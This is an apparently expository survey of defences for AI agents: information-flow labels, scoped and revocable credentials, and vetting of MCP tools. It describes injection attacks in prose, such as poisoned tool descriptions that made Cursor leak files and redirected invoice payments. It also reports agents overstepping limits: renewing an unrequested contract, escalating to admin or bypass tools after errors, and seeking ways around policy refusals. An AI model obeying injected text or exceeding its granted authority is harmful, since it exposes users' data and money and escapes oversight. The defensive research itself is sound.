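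CaMeL also uses far more tokens than an undefended agent. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task, the most of any defence tested. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's slowness to writing a program, rewriting it after errors and calling the quarantined model. Costa and colleagues did not count tokens for FIDES, but they say that they had not optimised it and that each question to the quarantined model adds a turn.

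### FIDES in Microsoft's and GitHub's products

Microsoft released FIDES on 20 May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts GitHub issues, much like Cline's. The tool that reads an issue labels the text untrusted. The tool that writes files cannot run while untrusted text is in the conversation, and the tool that posts comments cannot run if the agent has read anything private. If Cline's shell tool had had the file-writing tool's restriction, it would not have run after the agent read a stranger's issue.

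By default, the framework hides untrusted text from the main model and has a second model process it. Developers can turn this off and rely on the policy checks alone, which makes the agent easier to debug.

If a developer forgets to label a tool's output, the framework treats it as trusted and public by default, which leaves a security hole that nobody notices. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled output should count as untrusted instead. It should, because a forgotten label would then block a task, and somebody would notice.

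GitHub has added optional labels to the server that agents use to access its repositories. The server labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. This rule is coarse, because text that an employee pastes from the web into a private repository becomes trusted. GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, can check the labels, but this feature is experimental and covers only some of GitHub's own tools. Microsoft has also published a gateway that adds labels and policies to servers that have none. Companies can now try label tracking without building it themselves, but all of these features are optional and most are experimental.

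### Checks on the proposed action: PACE and PROVISO

FIDES and CaMeL assume that tool descriptions are honest. Li and colleagues drop this assumption in PACE, because agents now load tool descriptions and add-on skills written by strangers. They describe a skill that sends whatever email the model composes. One version comes with instructions to use a fixed template, and another with instructions to include a password from the conversation. Both versions have the same code, so a reviewer who checks only the code cannot tell them apart. PACE therefore decides on each tool call just before it runs, when the actual arguments are known.

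PACE makes two checks. The first builds a graph of where each argument came from and looks for a path from protected or attacker-influenced data to a risky effect. If it finds one, PACE works out the least disruptive way to break the path, which often means blocking the call. The second check compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorises, including the recipient, the budget and how long the permission lasts.

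In the version that Li and colleagues tested, a call that fails the first check can still go ahead if the second finds that the user authorised it, which keeps the agent useful. On AgentDojo, PACE reduced utility by at most three points with any of the three models, and the worst attack success rates for those models were 0%, 5.1% and 8.1%. An automated search for new attacks succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without PACE and on none with it, although zero successes in 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as 11%.

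However, Li and colleagues prove their full guarantee only for a stricter version that they did not test. A restored call may still follow the path that the first check was meant to cut. In their component study, the second check accounted for most of the security. PACE is therefore strong evidence for comparing actions with the user's request, but weaker evidence for cutting paths in a graph. The results are also uneven, with task completion falling from 66.7% to 33.3% on a subset of another benchmark, AgentDyn.

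*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small network to weigh provenance. In its running example, the user wants a bill paid to account B, but a line in the invoice redirects the money to account C. The amount may come from the invoice, but the recipient has to come from the user. PROVISO compares the proposed payment to C with an alternative, either a refusal or a payment to B, and picks the one with the higher predicted value. Paying B defeats the attack and still gets the bill paid, whereas a system that can only block would leave it unpaid.

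With PROVISO, an agent using Google's Gemma 4 31B completed 87.6% of AgentDojo tasks without attacks and 85.4% under attack, and 0.28% of attacks succeeded. PROVISO preserved far more of the agent's usefulness than FIDES did in 2025, but the tests used different models, and Yan and colleagues did not compare PROVISO with FIDES or CaMeL.

In exchange, PROVISO gives up any guarantee that the network will choose correctly, and Yan and colleagues did not test attacks designed to fool it. They trained it separately for each benchmark on examples with known outcomes. On AgentDojo, it also needs a copy of the environment so it can try both courses of action first, and a company may not have such a copy of its payment system. PROVISO is better suited to reducing errors before an enforced rule is applied than to replacing the rule.

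### The work of writing labels and policies

Somebody has to decide which sources are trustworthy, who may read what, and which tools can do damage. For each new server, Microsoft's gateway needs a description of every tool's output, a function that passes labels from arguments to results, and a policy. A large company may have hundreds of tools, and the people who understand them often don't write the security rules.

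The policies may take less work than this suggests. Costa and colleagues covered 27 AgentDojo tools with three general policies, using the plain integrity rule for 21 of them. Microsoft suggests starting from annotations that many tools already have. For example, a tool marked as read-only and confined to internal data could run freely, while one marked as destructive would always need review. PACE derives permissions from the user's request, and CaMeLoT can have a model turn a written request into formal rules.

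Accurate labels are difficult to assign because an email's recipient list does not show everyone it was later shared with, and a document can contain text from anywhere. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could upgrade a document to trusted after an injection detector has cleared it. But the guarantee would then depend on the detector, and an attacker can keep rewriting a document until it passes. Starting with a few accurate labels for the data that the most dangerous tools use is better than guessing a label for every file.

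### Tasks whose steps are in the data

Some users want the agent to act on what it reads. An agent asked to carry out the tasks in a to-do list, for example, must let the list influence its plan. Costa and colleagues report that the right steps depend on the data in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, and about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks.

Restricted answers handle the simpler cases, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. For other cases, Kolluri and colleagues let the agent ask the user to endorse a text. If the user confirms that an email containing ten tasks is genuine, the agent can read it without lowering its own label and carry out all ten with one confirmation instead of ten. The user then has to spot anything planted in the email, so endorsement works best for short texts from a known sender.

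Kolluri and colleagues also tell the planner about the labels and policies, which it could learn under FIDES only by having calls refused. The planner must justify opening a variable before opening it. With OpenAI's o3-mini and no human help, their system completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. They also argue that the usual comparison with an undefended agent is unfair to FIDES, because a company would require a person to approve that agent's consequential actions. That is right for payments and deletions, though many people do let agents run unsupervised.

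CaMeL's planner can prepare for what it might find by writing more branches. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* with agents that operate a computer through its screen, where almost every step depends on what appears. The agents' plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of the strongest models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. That is impressive for a planner that never sees the screen, but few users would accept the loss in performance.

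These methods do not help when the user wants the agent to follow a stranger's open-ended instructions. The agent cannot follow those instructions and also be protected from them, so it should refuse.

### False content in permitted actions

An attacker may succeed without a forbidden action. If Alex asks for a summary of three emails, an instruction in one of them can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and FIDES will send it. One AgentDojo injection is designed to make a travel assistant recommend a particular place. Costa and colleagues do not count this as an attack that FIDES should stop, because the recommendation does not leak data or change a tool call.

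They could stop it with a stricter policy that requires even a message's wording to come from trusted sources, but then the assistant could not pass on anything from the web or an outside email and would be of little use. They suggest showing the user the untrusted label next to the text. This is easy to do and transparent, but the user must still judge whether the hotel is good.

The problem is worse when the false content selects an action, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, an advertisement can imitate a cookie notice, and an agent whose plan includes closing cookie notices will click on it. The plan's integrity is intact because the click was part of the plan. CaMeL's policies help little here because a click at certain coordinates could do anything, unlike a call to a tool that sends email. Foerster and colleagues tried two probabilistic checks, comparing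 the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm the first model's reading, and built attacks aimed at the weaknesses of each.

Label tracking is therefore most useful when each tool has a specific function and the harm comes from an action, such as making a payment, deleting a file or sending a message to the wrong person. If the harm comes from somebody believing a false answer, the user still has to check the source.

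## Identities and credentials that last for one task

FIDES and CaMeL can stop a tool call before it leaves the harness. If a bad call gets past them, the receiving system accepts or rejects it based largely on its credential. An organisation can therefore limit the damage a fooled agent does by giving it credentials that cover only its current task and expire soon afterwards.

OpenAI's August 2026 guide recommends this arrangement. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build it from existing internet standards. The two are not independent endorsements, because the guide cites the paper and one of the paper's six authors works at OpenAI.

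### Status of the Internet-Draft

The paper, by Kasselman and colleagues, is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The last version under its original name, draft-klrc-aiagent-auth-03, dates from 6 July 2026. The IETF's WIMSE working group, which deals with the identity of software that runs across several systems, has since adopted the draft, and draft-ietf-wimse-aims has replaced it. By adopting the draft, the group agreed to work on it but did not make it a standard.

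The July version describes which existing standards to use for each part of the job and where they fall short, but it defines no new protocol. The minutes of the IETF's June meeting, *WIMSE Interim* (2026), record broad support for the work. But one participant, Yaron Sheffer, said the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards" and left unclear how its two main families of standards fit together.

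### Why shared accounts and borrowed logins fail

The quickest way to connect an agent to a company's systems is to give it the key to a service account that other programs already use, or run it under an employee's login. NIST's post *Back to the Future* describes both as old mistakes that agents make worse.

Suppose five agents share one account on a finance system and one of them pays the wrong supplier. The log records that the account made the payment, but not which agent made it, who asked for it or what it was for. If the agent uses an employee's login instead, the payment is recorded under the name of that employee, who may have known nothing about it. In both cases the agent can do everything the account can do, whatever its task, and keeps that access after the task ends. A plain key also works for anyone who obtains it, as Cline's npm token did.

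Companies have a practical reason for sharing credentials anyway. Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, points out that employees create agents for individual chat channels, repositories or build pipelines, but usually can't issue credentials on the systems those agents will use. Nobody sets up a credential for each agent, so they all share one. In Carleton's exploratory draft, which builds on the scheme by Kasselman and colleagues, the platform that hosts the agents signs a short statement identifying each one. An outside service that has agreed once to trust the platform then accepts new agents without further setup. The draft covers only agents acting on their own behalf, not those acting for a user.

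### One credential from start to finish

Suppose Dana, who works in accounts, asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The steps below follow OpenAI's guide, and the technical detail comes from the Internet-Draft.

The agent's runtime (the running copy of its software) must first authenticate, or prove its identity, to a credential service. The service checks, for example, which platform the runtime is on and whether its software is the expected version. It then issues a short-lived credential that ties the agent's unique identifier to a cryptographic key. Kasselman and colleagues require that the language model never have access to any credential, so that injected text cannot cause the model to reveal one.

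This proves the invoice agent's identity but gives it no right to pay anything. Dana has to delegate that right, which means giving the agent limited authority to act on Dana's behalf. In OpenAI's account, the request creates a task token that binds the runtime to Dana and to a permitted purpose and scope. The Internet-Draft relies on OAuth instead of a dedicated task token. OAuth is the standard behind the screens where you approve an app's access to your calendar. Dana logs in and approves the access, and an authorisation server issues an access token that names both the agent and Dana. The agent never handles Dana's password. OAuth's usual fields do not include the purpose of the task, so a company would have to add a field for it.

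The next step is token exchange, in which the holder of one token trades it for another, usually narrower one. The harness trades the task token for a credential that can only make payments on the payment system and expires after a few minutes. If the payment system consists of several internal services, it can exchange that credential for a transaction token, which is fixed to the details of one transaction. A thief who found the transaction token in a log file could not use it to pay a larger amount. Kasselman and colleagues warn that tools should not forward the token they received instead of exchanging it, because a thief could use the forwarded token to start a different transaction.

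The payment system then makes its own authorisation decision about what the authenticated agent may do. It checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and meant for this system, and compares the agent, the user and the requested action with its own rules. This second check is needed because the authorisation server may have issued the token before the agent had settled on an amount or a recipient, while the payment system can check the actual payment.

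Finally, the credential expires. If something goes wrong before then, an administrator can revoke it. Systems that subscribe to the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for passing on security events, are notified and must stop relying on cached tokens and decisions that are no longer valid. The logs record the identifiers of both the agent and Dana, so an investigator can later connect the payment to the request.

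### Paying an invoice and renewing a contract

OpenAI's own example shows a problem with this scheme. An agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Invoice processing would stop without the service, so the agent tries to pay for a renewal. The supplier and the amount may both be permitted, but the renewal would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to enter.

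An employee would probably recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask a manager. Conventional software would stop because its rules cover only invoices. An agent can correctly work out that the renewal would help with its task and take that as permission to go ahead.

A scope is the part of a credential that limits what it can be used for. It can easily specify the service, action, amount and duration. The table applies an example scope to five requests. This scope lets an agent use the payment system to pay approved suppliers up to €2,000 per payment until 5 p.m. today.

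| Request | Result of the scope check | Did Dana ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the €1,200 invoice | Allowed | Yes |
| Pay €12,000 to the same supplier | Refused, because the amount is too high | No |
| Pay the €1,200 invoice tomorrow morning | Refused, because the credential has expired | Yes, but late |
| Pay €300 to renew the signing subscription | Allowed, if the service is an approved supplier | No |
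| Pay the €1,200 invoice a second time | Allowed | No |

A more detailed scope, limiting the credential to one approved invoice and one use, would let the payment system refuse both the renewal and the duplicate. NIST mentions an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, designed for grants of this kind. The company can also leave contract signing out of the agent's permissions and require a separate approval for new commitments, as OpenAI recommends.

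This works well for invoices because a company knows which ones it has approved before the agent starts. It works badly for a request such as "sort out our supplier problems", where the agent has to discover what needs doing. A list of services, amounts and times can't show whether a particular payment serves that request, so a person or other software has to judge it.

### What scoped tokens stopped in tests

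Good evidence supports the central part of the scheme, the scope check at the resource. No experiment described here measured the whole scheme, from the runtime's proof of identity to revocation.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, gave five small open models 128 tasks involving files, calendars, email and payments. Each task exposed the model to injected instructions. Hagverdiyev recorded the model's next request and submitted it unchanged under different kinds of credential, resetting the environment each time. Differences in the results therefore came from the credentials and not from variation in the model's choices.

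The models made 6,374 valid decisions after reading the injected text, and 2,054 of those decisions were requests outside the task. With a broad token, 1,649 of these requests went through and the other 405 failed for unrelated reasons. With a token limited to the task's actions and resources, none of them went through, and the service did not refuse any request within the task.

As Hagverdiyev acknowledges, a correctly working check should produce zero. The figure of 1,649 is more useful because it measures how much harm the check prevented without making the models harder to fool.

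Hagverdiyev also tried two additions to the scoped token. One tied the token to a key held by the agent, so that a thief could not use the token alone. The other moved the access decision to a separate policy program. Neither stopped any additional harmful requests, because the scoped token alone had already stopped them all. The key still matters against token theft, which this part of the experiment did not test.

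The evidence on how useful the agents remained is less clear. After a refusal, they continued safely in 54% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model, but the main experiment did not check whether they finished their tasks. In a small trial on AgentDojo, the scoped token reduced successful attacks from 11 of 24 runs to none. The agent completed the user's task in only five runs with the broad token and six with the scoped one, so the trial provides little evidence of whether scoping the token makes agents less useful.

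Scoped tokens did not help when the harmful action was within scope. In one of Hagverdiyev's pilot runs, an agent paid a legitimate bill twice. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports a more direct test with an agent that could delete files. When injected text named a file outside the token's scope, the agent attempted a deletion in 26 of 36 trials and never succeeded, but when the file was inside the scope, the agent deleted it in 31 of 42 trials.

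The same experiments show that a scope is effective only if the resource's check correctly identifies what a request will touch. Some requests used a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location. A check that compared only the text of the file path allowed all 34 of these requests, whereas a stricter check refused them all.

### Who writes the scope

Hagverdiyev wrote the correct scope for every task by hand. In a company, people or software have to do this thousands of times. Kasselman and colleagues call the task the agent's "mission" and expect a planning step to translate it into access requirements, but their draft does not cover that step. Planning is the hardest part of the scheme. If the agent's own model does it after reading untrusted text, an attacker can influence the scope too.

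Automating the step seems to depend on how precisely people phrase their requests. Hagverdiyev cites results for PAuth, a system that derives limits from the wording of a task. Without asking the user, it could authorise 71 of 100 tasks as originally written, and all 100 when they were worded more precisely.

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, doubts that companies can limit access to single tasks at scale. They grant permissions by role and change them slowly, but an agent's assigned work can change every hour, and no organisation rewrites its access policies for every ticket. This fairly describes most companies today. Automatic token exchange is meant to avoid the rewriting by changing the tokens and not the policy, but it still needs an accurate record of which agent has which assignment. Kanchi's simulations had such a record, and a monitor blocked every attempt by one agent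 to act on another's work. An agent could still harm its rival by overstating the urgency of its own incident, which it was authorised to edit.

### Delegation to other agents

An agent often hands part of its work to sub-agents. Dana's agent might use one to read the invoice and another to look up the purchase order. If both receive a copy of the original token, either could make the payment, and the payment system could not identify which agent had made it.

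Each handover should therefore narrow the authority. A sub-agent must be limited to actions the first agent may perform, and its access must end no later than the first agent's. The invoice reader would get permission to read one file for a few minutes. Token exchange can produce such a credential if the authorisation server checks each new request against the token it came from.

The danger is greater when the sub-agent has more authority than the agent that calls it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Perplexity's response to a US government enquiry, describe a form of the confused deputy problem in which someone manipulates an outer agent into instructing a more privileged inner one. The inner agent should act on the authority passed down from the user, not on its own account's permissions. Li, Zhang and colleagues also warn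 of implicit delegation, where one agent triggers another's actions through a shared file or memory. The agents pass no token in that case, so there may be no chain of authority to check.

According to a draft on delegation between organisations submitted to the IETF, a full chain has to show which software is acting, what authority it holds, who delegated that authority and through how many intermediaries, and which person it ultimately acts for. The draft adds that another company may need to get this information without contacting the first company at the time of the call. Kasselman and colleagues' draft covers little of this, and participants at the June meeting asked for chains of several agents and specific examples of delegation.

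Narrower permissions do not control what a sub-agent writes. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a system whose permissions are tied to a purpose and can only shrink as agents pass them on. It proves that narrowing permissions cannot cover every case and must be combined with controls on content. For example, an assistant may read a customer record and then ask a sub-agent to write a note. The sub-agent may be entitled to write the note, but the note can still contain confidential details from the record. Labels like those in FIDES address that problem, which is a good reason to use them alongside narrower permissions.

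### Access that outlasts a stopped task

An agent may keep its access after an employee stops it. OpenAI's guide treats stopping execution and revoking authority as separate operations. A token issued to another service may remain valid after the task ends, and work already under way may continue after somebody revokes the token.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, set out what each signal actually establishes.

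| Signal | What it establishes | What may still be active |
|---|---|---|
| The service acknowledges a cancellation | It has accepted the request or tried to cancel | The underlying work, sub-tasks and messages already sent |
| The agent's process exits | That process has ended | Remote tasks, queues, timers and other credentials |
| The server revokes a token | That token is no longer valid | Tokens derived from it and work already accepted |

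Suppose Dana's agent has placed a payment in a queue. Dana cancels the task, the process exits and the server revokes the token. A separate program can still complete the payment because it uses its own credential. Zhu and Wang propose retiring the original authority centrally and adding a barrier at each service to refuse later actions that depend on that authority. In a small simulated test, an action the agent had already scheduled still went through after cancellation alone or central retirement alone, but failed once the barrier was in place.

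Clicking "cancel" may not stop an agent's action, and the manager who clicks it has no way of knowing whether it will. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested controls in several agent frameworks and found that the result could depend on the programming language. The same tool stopped cleanly in one Python setup, but its action still took effect in Node.js, or in Python when the tool ran on a separate thread.

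The most direct remedy is to check an agent's authority at the moment its action takes effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, had agents fix software bugs and publish the result, but withdrew permission to publish just before the end. A publishing service that checked only whether the software and its destination had changed let all 12 releases through despite the withdrawn permission. A service that also checked for current permission blocked all 12. In 11 of those cases, the agent then published to a test environment, for which it had separate permission, so the work was not wasted. The extra check added less than a millisecond on average compared with a simpler authorisation check, in a process lasting about 50 milliseconds, which is a very small delay for payments and releases.

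Many services cannot check live whether a token is still valid before every action, so they rely on short-lived tokens instead. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares the two approaches. Asking a central service whether a token is still valid adds a network request to each transaction. Tokens that last about five minutes avoid that request, but agents must keep renewing them, and a revoked token still works until it expires.

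Under Carleton's scheme, a retired agent can keep its access for at most the remaining life of the platform's signed statement plus the life of the access token. The statement in Carleton's example lasts five minutes, so a retired agent could keep its access for up to 15 minutes with a ten-minute token, or up to 65 minutes with a one-hour token.

Revoking too much is also a problem. A shared agent may work for both the billing and the scheduling teams. If billing withdraws its permission, the agent should lose its authority over billing and keep the rest. Most existing mechanisms revoke a whole credential or identity, so an administrator may have to choose between interrupting unrelated work and leaving the unwanted access in place. *VERA* (2026) is a method for revoking a single permission like this.

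### Work at NIST and the OpenID Foundation

NIST opened its work on the subject in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Among other questions, NIST asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, and how to issue and revoke an agent's keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

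NIST has since published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI), NIST is still asking for feedback on what the project should cover and whether it should include a demonstration. Companies therefore have no finished NIST guideline for agent identity. But NIST says in its post that they can already use existing standards to issue short-lived, tightly scoped tokens for particular services, and there is no good reason to wait for the guideline before doing that.

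The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, is working on how software requests authorisation decisions and what happens after a refusal. Its AuthZEN specification gives applications a common way to consult an outside policy service. Two newer drafts, AARP and COAZ, apply this to agents. Nick Davis of Okta, which supports the work, says that an agent that meets a policy limit today tries increasingly complex ways around it. The drafts would let the agent respond to the refusal and continue only once the policy allows it. In the invoice case, the agent would have a proper way to ask for permission to renew the subscription and would be less likely to look for another way to pay.

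## Loading tools through the Model Context Protocol

A task-scoped credential limits what an agent can do with a tool, but the agent first has to learn about the tool. Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface to tools that run on separate servers. By July 2026, the main MCP software libraries had almost half a billion downloads a month, according to the MCP project. Whoever runs a server also writes its tool descriptions, so connecting an agent to the server lets that operator add text to the model's prompt.

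### What happens when an agent connects

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the official specification, describes the exchange between a server and a client, the part of the harness that communicates with servers.

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools.
2. The server returns a definition of each one. A weather tool might have the name `get_weather`, a one-line description and an input format with a single text field for the location.
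3. The harness adds the definitions to the model's prompt.
4. The model picks a tool and fills in its inputs, for example "New York".
5. The client sends the call to the server, which runs the tool, and passes the result back to the model.

The model usually can't see a tool's code, so it relies on the tool's name, description and input format. The description is text from outside the organisation and can carry an injection, just as a web page can. It usually enters the prompt before the agent has done any work, so FIDES and CaMeL have to assume that tool descriptions can be trusted.

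A tool's definition can also include annotations, such as the read-only and destructive marks that Microsoft suggests as a starting point for policies. But an operator can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files, so clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol project recommends using annotations for convenience and relying on network controls or sandboxing for guarantees.

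### The April 2025 demonstration

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) showed that a server's operator could obtain a user's private files through a tool description alone. The security company connected Cursor, a popular coding agent, to a server that offered a tool for adding numbers. Hidden instructions in the tool's description led the agent to read private files and pass their contents to the server as an extra input. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show the full input.

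In another test, Invariant Labs connected a trusted server with a tool for sending email. The arithmetic tool's description changed how the agent used the email tool, and the agent sent messages to the attacker's address even when the user had named a different recipient. This kind of attack only requires the agent to load the malicious tool's description, not to call the tool.

Invariant Labs also warned that a server's operator could change a tool's description after the user had approved the tool. Even a user who checked the server carefully before approving it could therefore be exposed later. The user's activity log might contain only calls to trusted tools.

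These tests are poor evidence of how often the attack would work today, because they used a 2025 version of one client and models have since become more resistant to injection. But the underlying weakness is a practical concern, as the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) reports critical vulnerabilities and data leaks in deployments of MCP and other agent software.

### What has changed since

As of its July 2026 version, MCP requires a server to offer the same tool list on every connection, although the list can depend on the caller's permissions and can change over time. A security reviewer should therefore see the same tools as an agent with the same permissions. Each call also carries the tool's name in a message header, so a company's gateway can block a tool without reading the rest of the message.

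Clients can subscribe to notices that a tool list has changed, and servers must specify how long a client may treat its copy as fresh. The protocol's changelog lists no requirement for operators to sign tool descriptions or for clients to seek approval again after a change. A malicious operator can also change a description without sending the notice. The protocol therefore still allows operators to change descriptions after approval, which Invariant Labs warned about.

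The specification recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before sending them, which would have made the private data visible in Cursor's dialog. According to the March post, most clients still treated installing a server as the sign that the user trusted it, and none showed annotations in approval prompts. Developers of autonomous agents often regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing, while large companies want more detailed annotations. Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open at the time, but the July changelog includes none of them, so a company that wants stricter checks has to add them itself.

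### Approved registries and fixed versions

OpenAI recommends a registry of approved tools that records each tool's owner, its expected effect and the agents that may use it. A gateway can then block any tool not in the registry. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, GitHub uses such a gateway to control which tools are visible to its agentic workflows.

Each entry should cover a specific action, because searching support tickets is much less risky than administering the ticket system. It should identify the server as well as the tool, because two servers can offer a tool called `search`. MCP does not guarantee that server names are unique either.

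Approval applies only to the version that somebody reviewed. Invariant Labs recommends fixing the version of each server and storing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes, of each tool's description. The client checks the current description against the stored hash before using the tool. A company should hash the whole definition, including the input format, because a new input field can be used to leak data. The table shows what this comparison would catch.

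| What the operator changes | Would comparing definitions catch it? |
|---|---|
| The wording of a description | Yes |
| The inputs a tool accepts | Yes |
| The code behind an unchanged definition | No, but fixing the software version would if the company runs the server itself |
| The text a tool returns | No |

When the comparison fails, somebody has to decide whether the change is safe. OpenAI gives the example of a read-only connector that gains a write action in an update. The new action should stay blocked until the tool's owner has reviewed it. Reviewing changes takes work, because a corrected spelling mistake triggers the same hold as an attack. But a reviewer who approved wording changes without checking them would miss the kind of change that Invariant Labs described.

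Scanners can help review tool descriptions. Ten days after its warning, Invariant Labs released a tool that looks for poisoned descriptions and later changes to them (*Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025). Software can detect a changed description with certainty, but judging whether the new wording is malicious is much harder. OpenAI therefore treats scanning as a supplement to known origins and enforced limits.

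### Testing tools in combination

Two tools that are safe separately can be dangerous together. The March post explains this with Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which says that an agent is at risk of leaking data if it can read private data, read untrusted content and send information out. A tool that searches email may provide only some of these abilities, so its risk depends on what else the agent has loaded. Researchers have demonstrated the problem by combining a malicious calendar entry, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer.

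Users often connect several servers to one agent, so no server's operator can assess the whole set. OpenAI recommends testing combinations of tools before use, particularly access to sensitive data combined with external messaging, or a shell combined with unrestricted network access. Testing every combination is impractical, since 40 tools already make 780 pairs. It is easier to record which of Willison's three capabilities each tool provides and examine the sets of tools that together provide all three.

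One reader of Willison's newsletter proposed that the harness enforce this by never allowing all three in a run that has read untrusted content. That would work well for a coding agent that doesn't need to read strangers' messages. But an email assistant needs all three to answer an outside email, so it needs finer controls such as data labels.

### Loading tools on demand

If an agent has hundreds of tools, their definitions take up much of the prompt, and the model has more chances to confuse similar tools. A harness can instead load a few definitions at the start and fetch others when the agent needs them.

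The main reasons to load tool definitions only when they are needed are to reduce cost and improve accuracy. Shorter prompts cost less, although the saving is smaller when a model provider can reuse its processing of an unchanged prompt. The July version of MCP recommends that servers list their tools in a fixed order, partly to allow this reuse. Adding definitions partway through a task can change the beginning of the prompt and prevent some of the reuse. Accuracy can fall if the harness fails to load a tool that the task needs.

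The effect of on-demand loading on security depends on who chooses the tools. If the model can search the full catalogue and load anything it finds, injected text can make it load a payment tool, so the agent has as much authority as before. On-demand loading would still keep some poisoned descriptions out of the prompt. In Invariant Labs' email test, the malicious tool was for arithmetic, which sending a message did not require, so the harness would not have needed to load it.

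The protection is stronger if the harness fixes the set of tools before the agent reads any outside text. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested a defence of this kind on AgentDojo. A model selects the tools that the user's request needs, and the harness removes the rest. This defence stopped fewer attacks than their own system and reduced task completion more. They attribute both results to the fact that it can only keep or remove whole tools. An agent that needs to email one colleague keeps a tool that can email anyone, while an agent working from a to-do list may lose a tool it later needs.

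### Choosing a stronger tool than necessary

Even without an attacker, an agent with several suitable tools may choose one with more authority than the task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 544 simulated tasks covering areas such as databases, healthcare and education. Each task came with three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones. Two AI judges and human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task on its own.

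The first call to each lower-privilege tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and later calls succeeded. The higher-privilege tools worked immediately. The researchers counted it as a failure if, within five turns, the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying every lower-privilege one.

In one task, a user asked for a higher request limit on a service in a test environment, and a small Qwen model went straight to an administrator's override. In another, the tool for enrolling a student was briefly unavailable, and the model switched to one that bypassed the enrolment rules.

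Six of the 11 main models failed in more than 30% of tasks. The failure rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since the study.

The errors explain much of the behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in only five tasks, but did so in 13 after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two. Because every weaker tool failed at first, these rates are probably higher than a company would see when its systems work normally. They better indicate what an agent does during an outage, when people may be too busy to watch it closely.

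Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It reduced one Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of unnecessarily strong tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because increasing a request limit is an acceptable task, and the problem is how the agent does it.

Yang and colleagues then tried a system prompt with instructions to prefer the least-privileged tool and to retry before moving to a more privileged one. The prompt reduced the failure rate, but it helped less after the lower-privilege tools returned errors.

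Further training worked better. It began with examples of good choices, then used reinforcement learning to reward models for finishing with lower-privilege tools and penalise them for escalating too early. Qwen3-8B's failure rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and a small reasoning model's fell to 18.9%. The trained models kept at least 95.8% of their original scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool selection.

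The training tasks were separate from the test tasks but used the same pattern of one error followed by success, so the models may have partly learned that a second attempt works in this simulator. Even if the improvement carries over fully to real systems, a 19% failure rate is far too high for a tool that can override production settings. The harness should load that tool only when the task needs it.

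### Progent's rules for each call

Sometimes an agent does need a powerful tool, but only for one recipient or one file. Progent, the system by Shi and colleagues, checks the name and inputs of every tool call against a list of rules outside the model. A simplified rule might be:

`allow send_slack_msg when to = "alice"`

The agent can then send Alice any message on Slack, but messages to anyone else fail. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns an explanation so that the agent can continue with the task.

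Writing such rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model drafts them. For example, a user might ask an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice.

1. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack. The policy model proposes adding tools to read email, look up the user's Slack name and send a Slack message. This expands the agent's authority, so somebody has to approve it.
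3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`. The policy model limits Slack messages to that name, which Progent accepts automatically because it only narrows the policy.
4. One of the recent messages contains an injection that asks the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. If it fools the policy model into proposing an email-sending tool, Progent identifies the change as another expansion and holds it for approval.

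Progent uses a solver (a program that checks logical conditions) rather than a language model to determine whether a new policy would allow calls that the current one forbids. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only if *A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*. Injected text therefore cannot expand the policy without approval.

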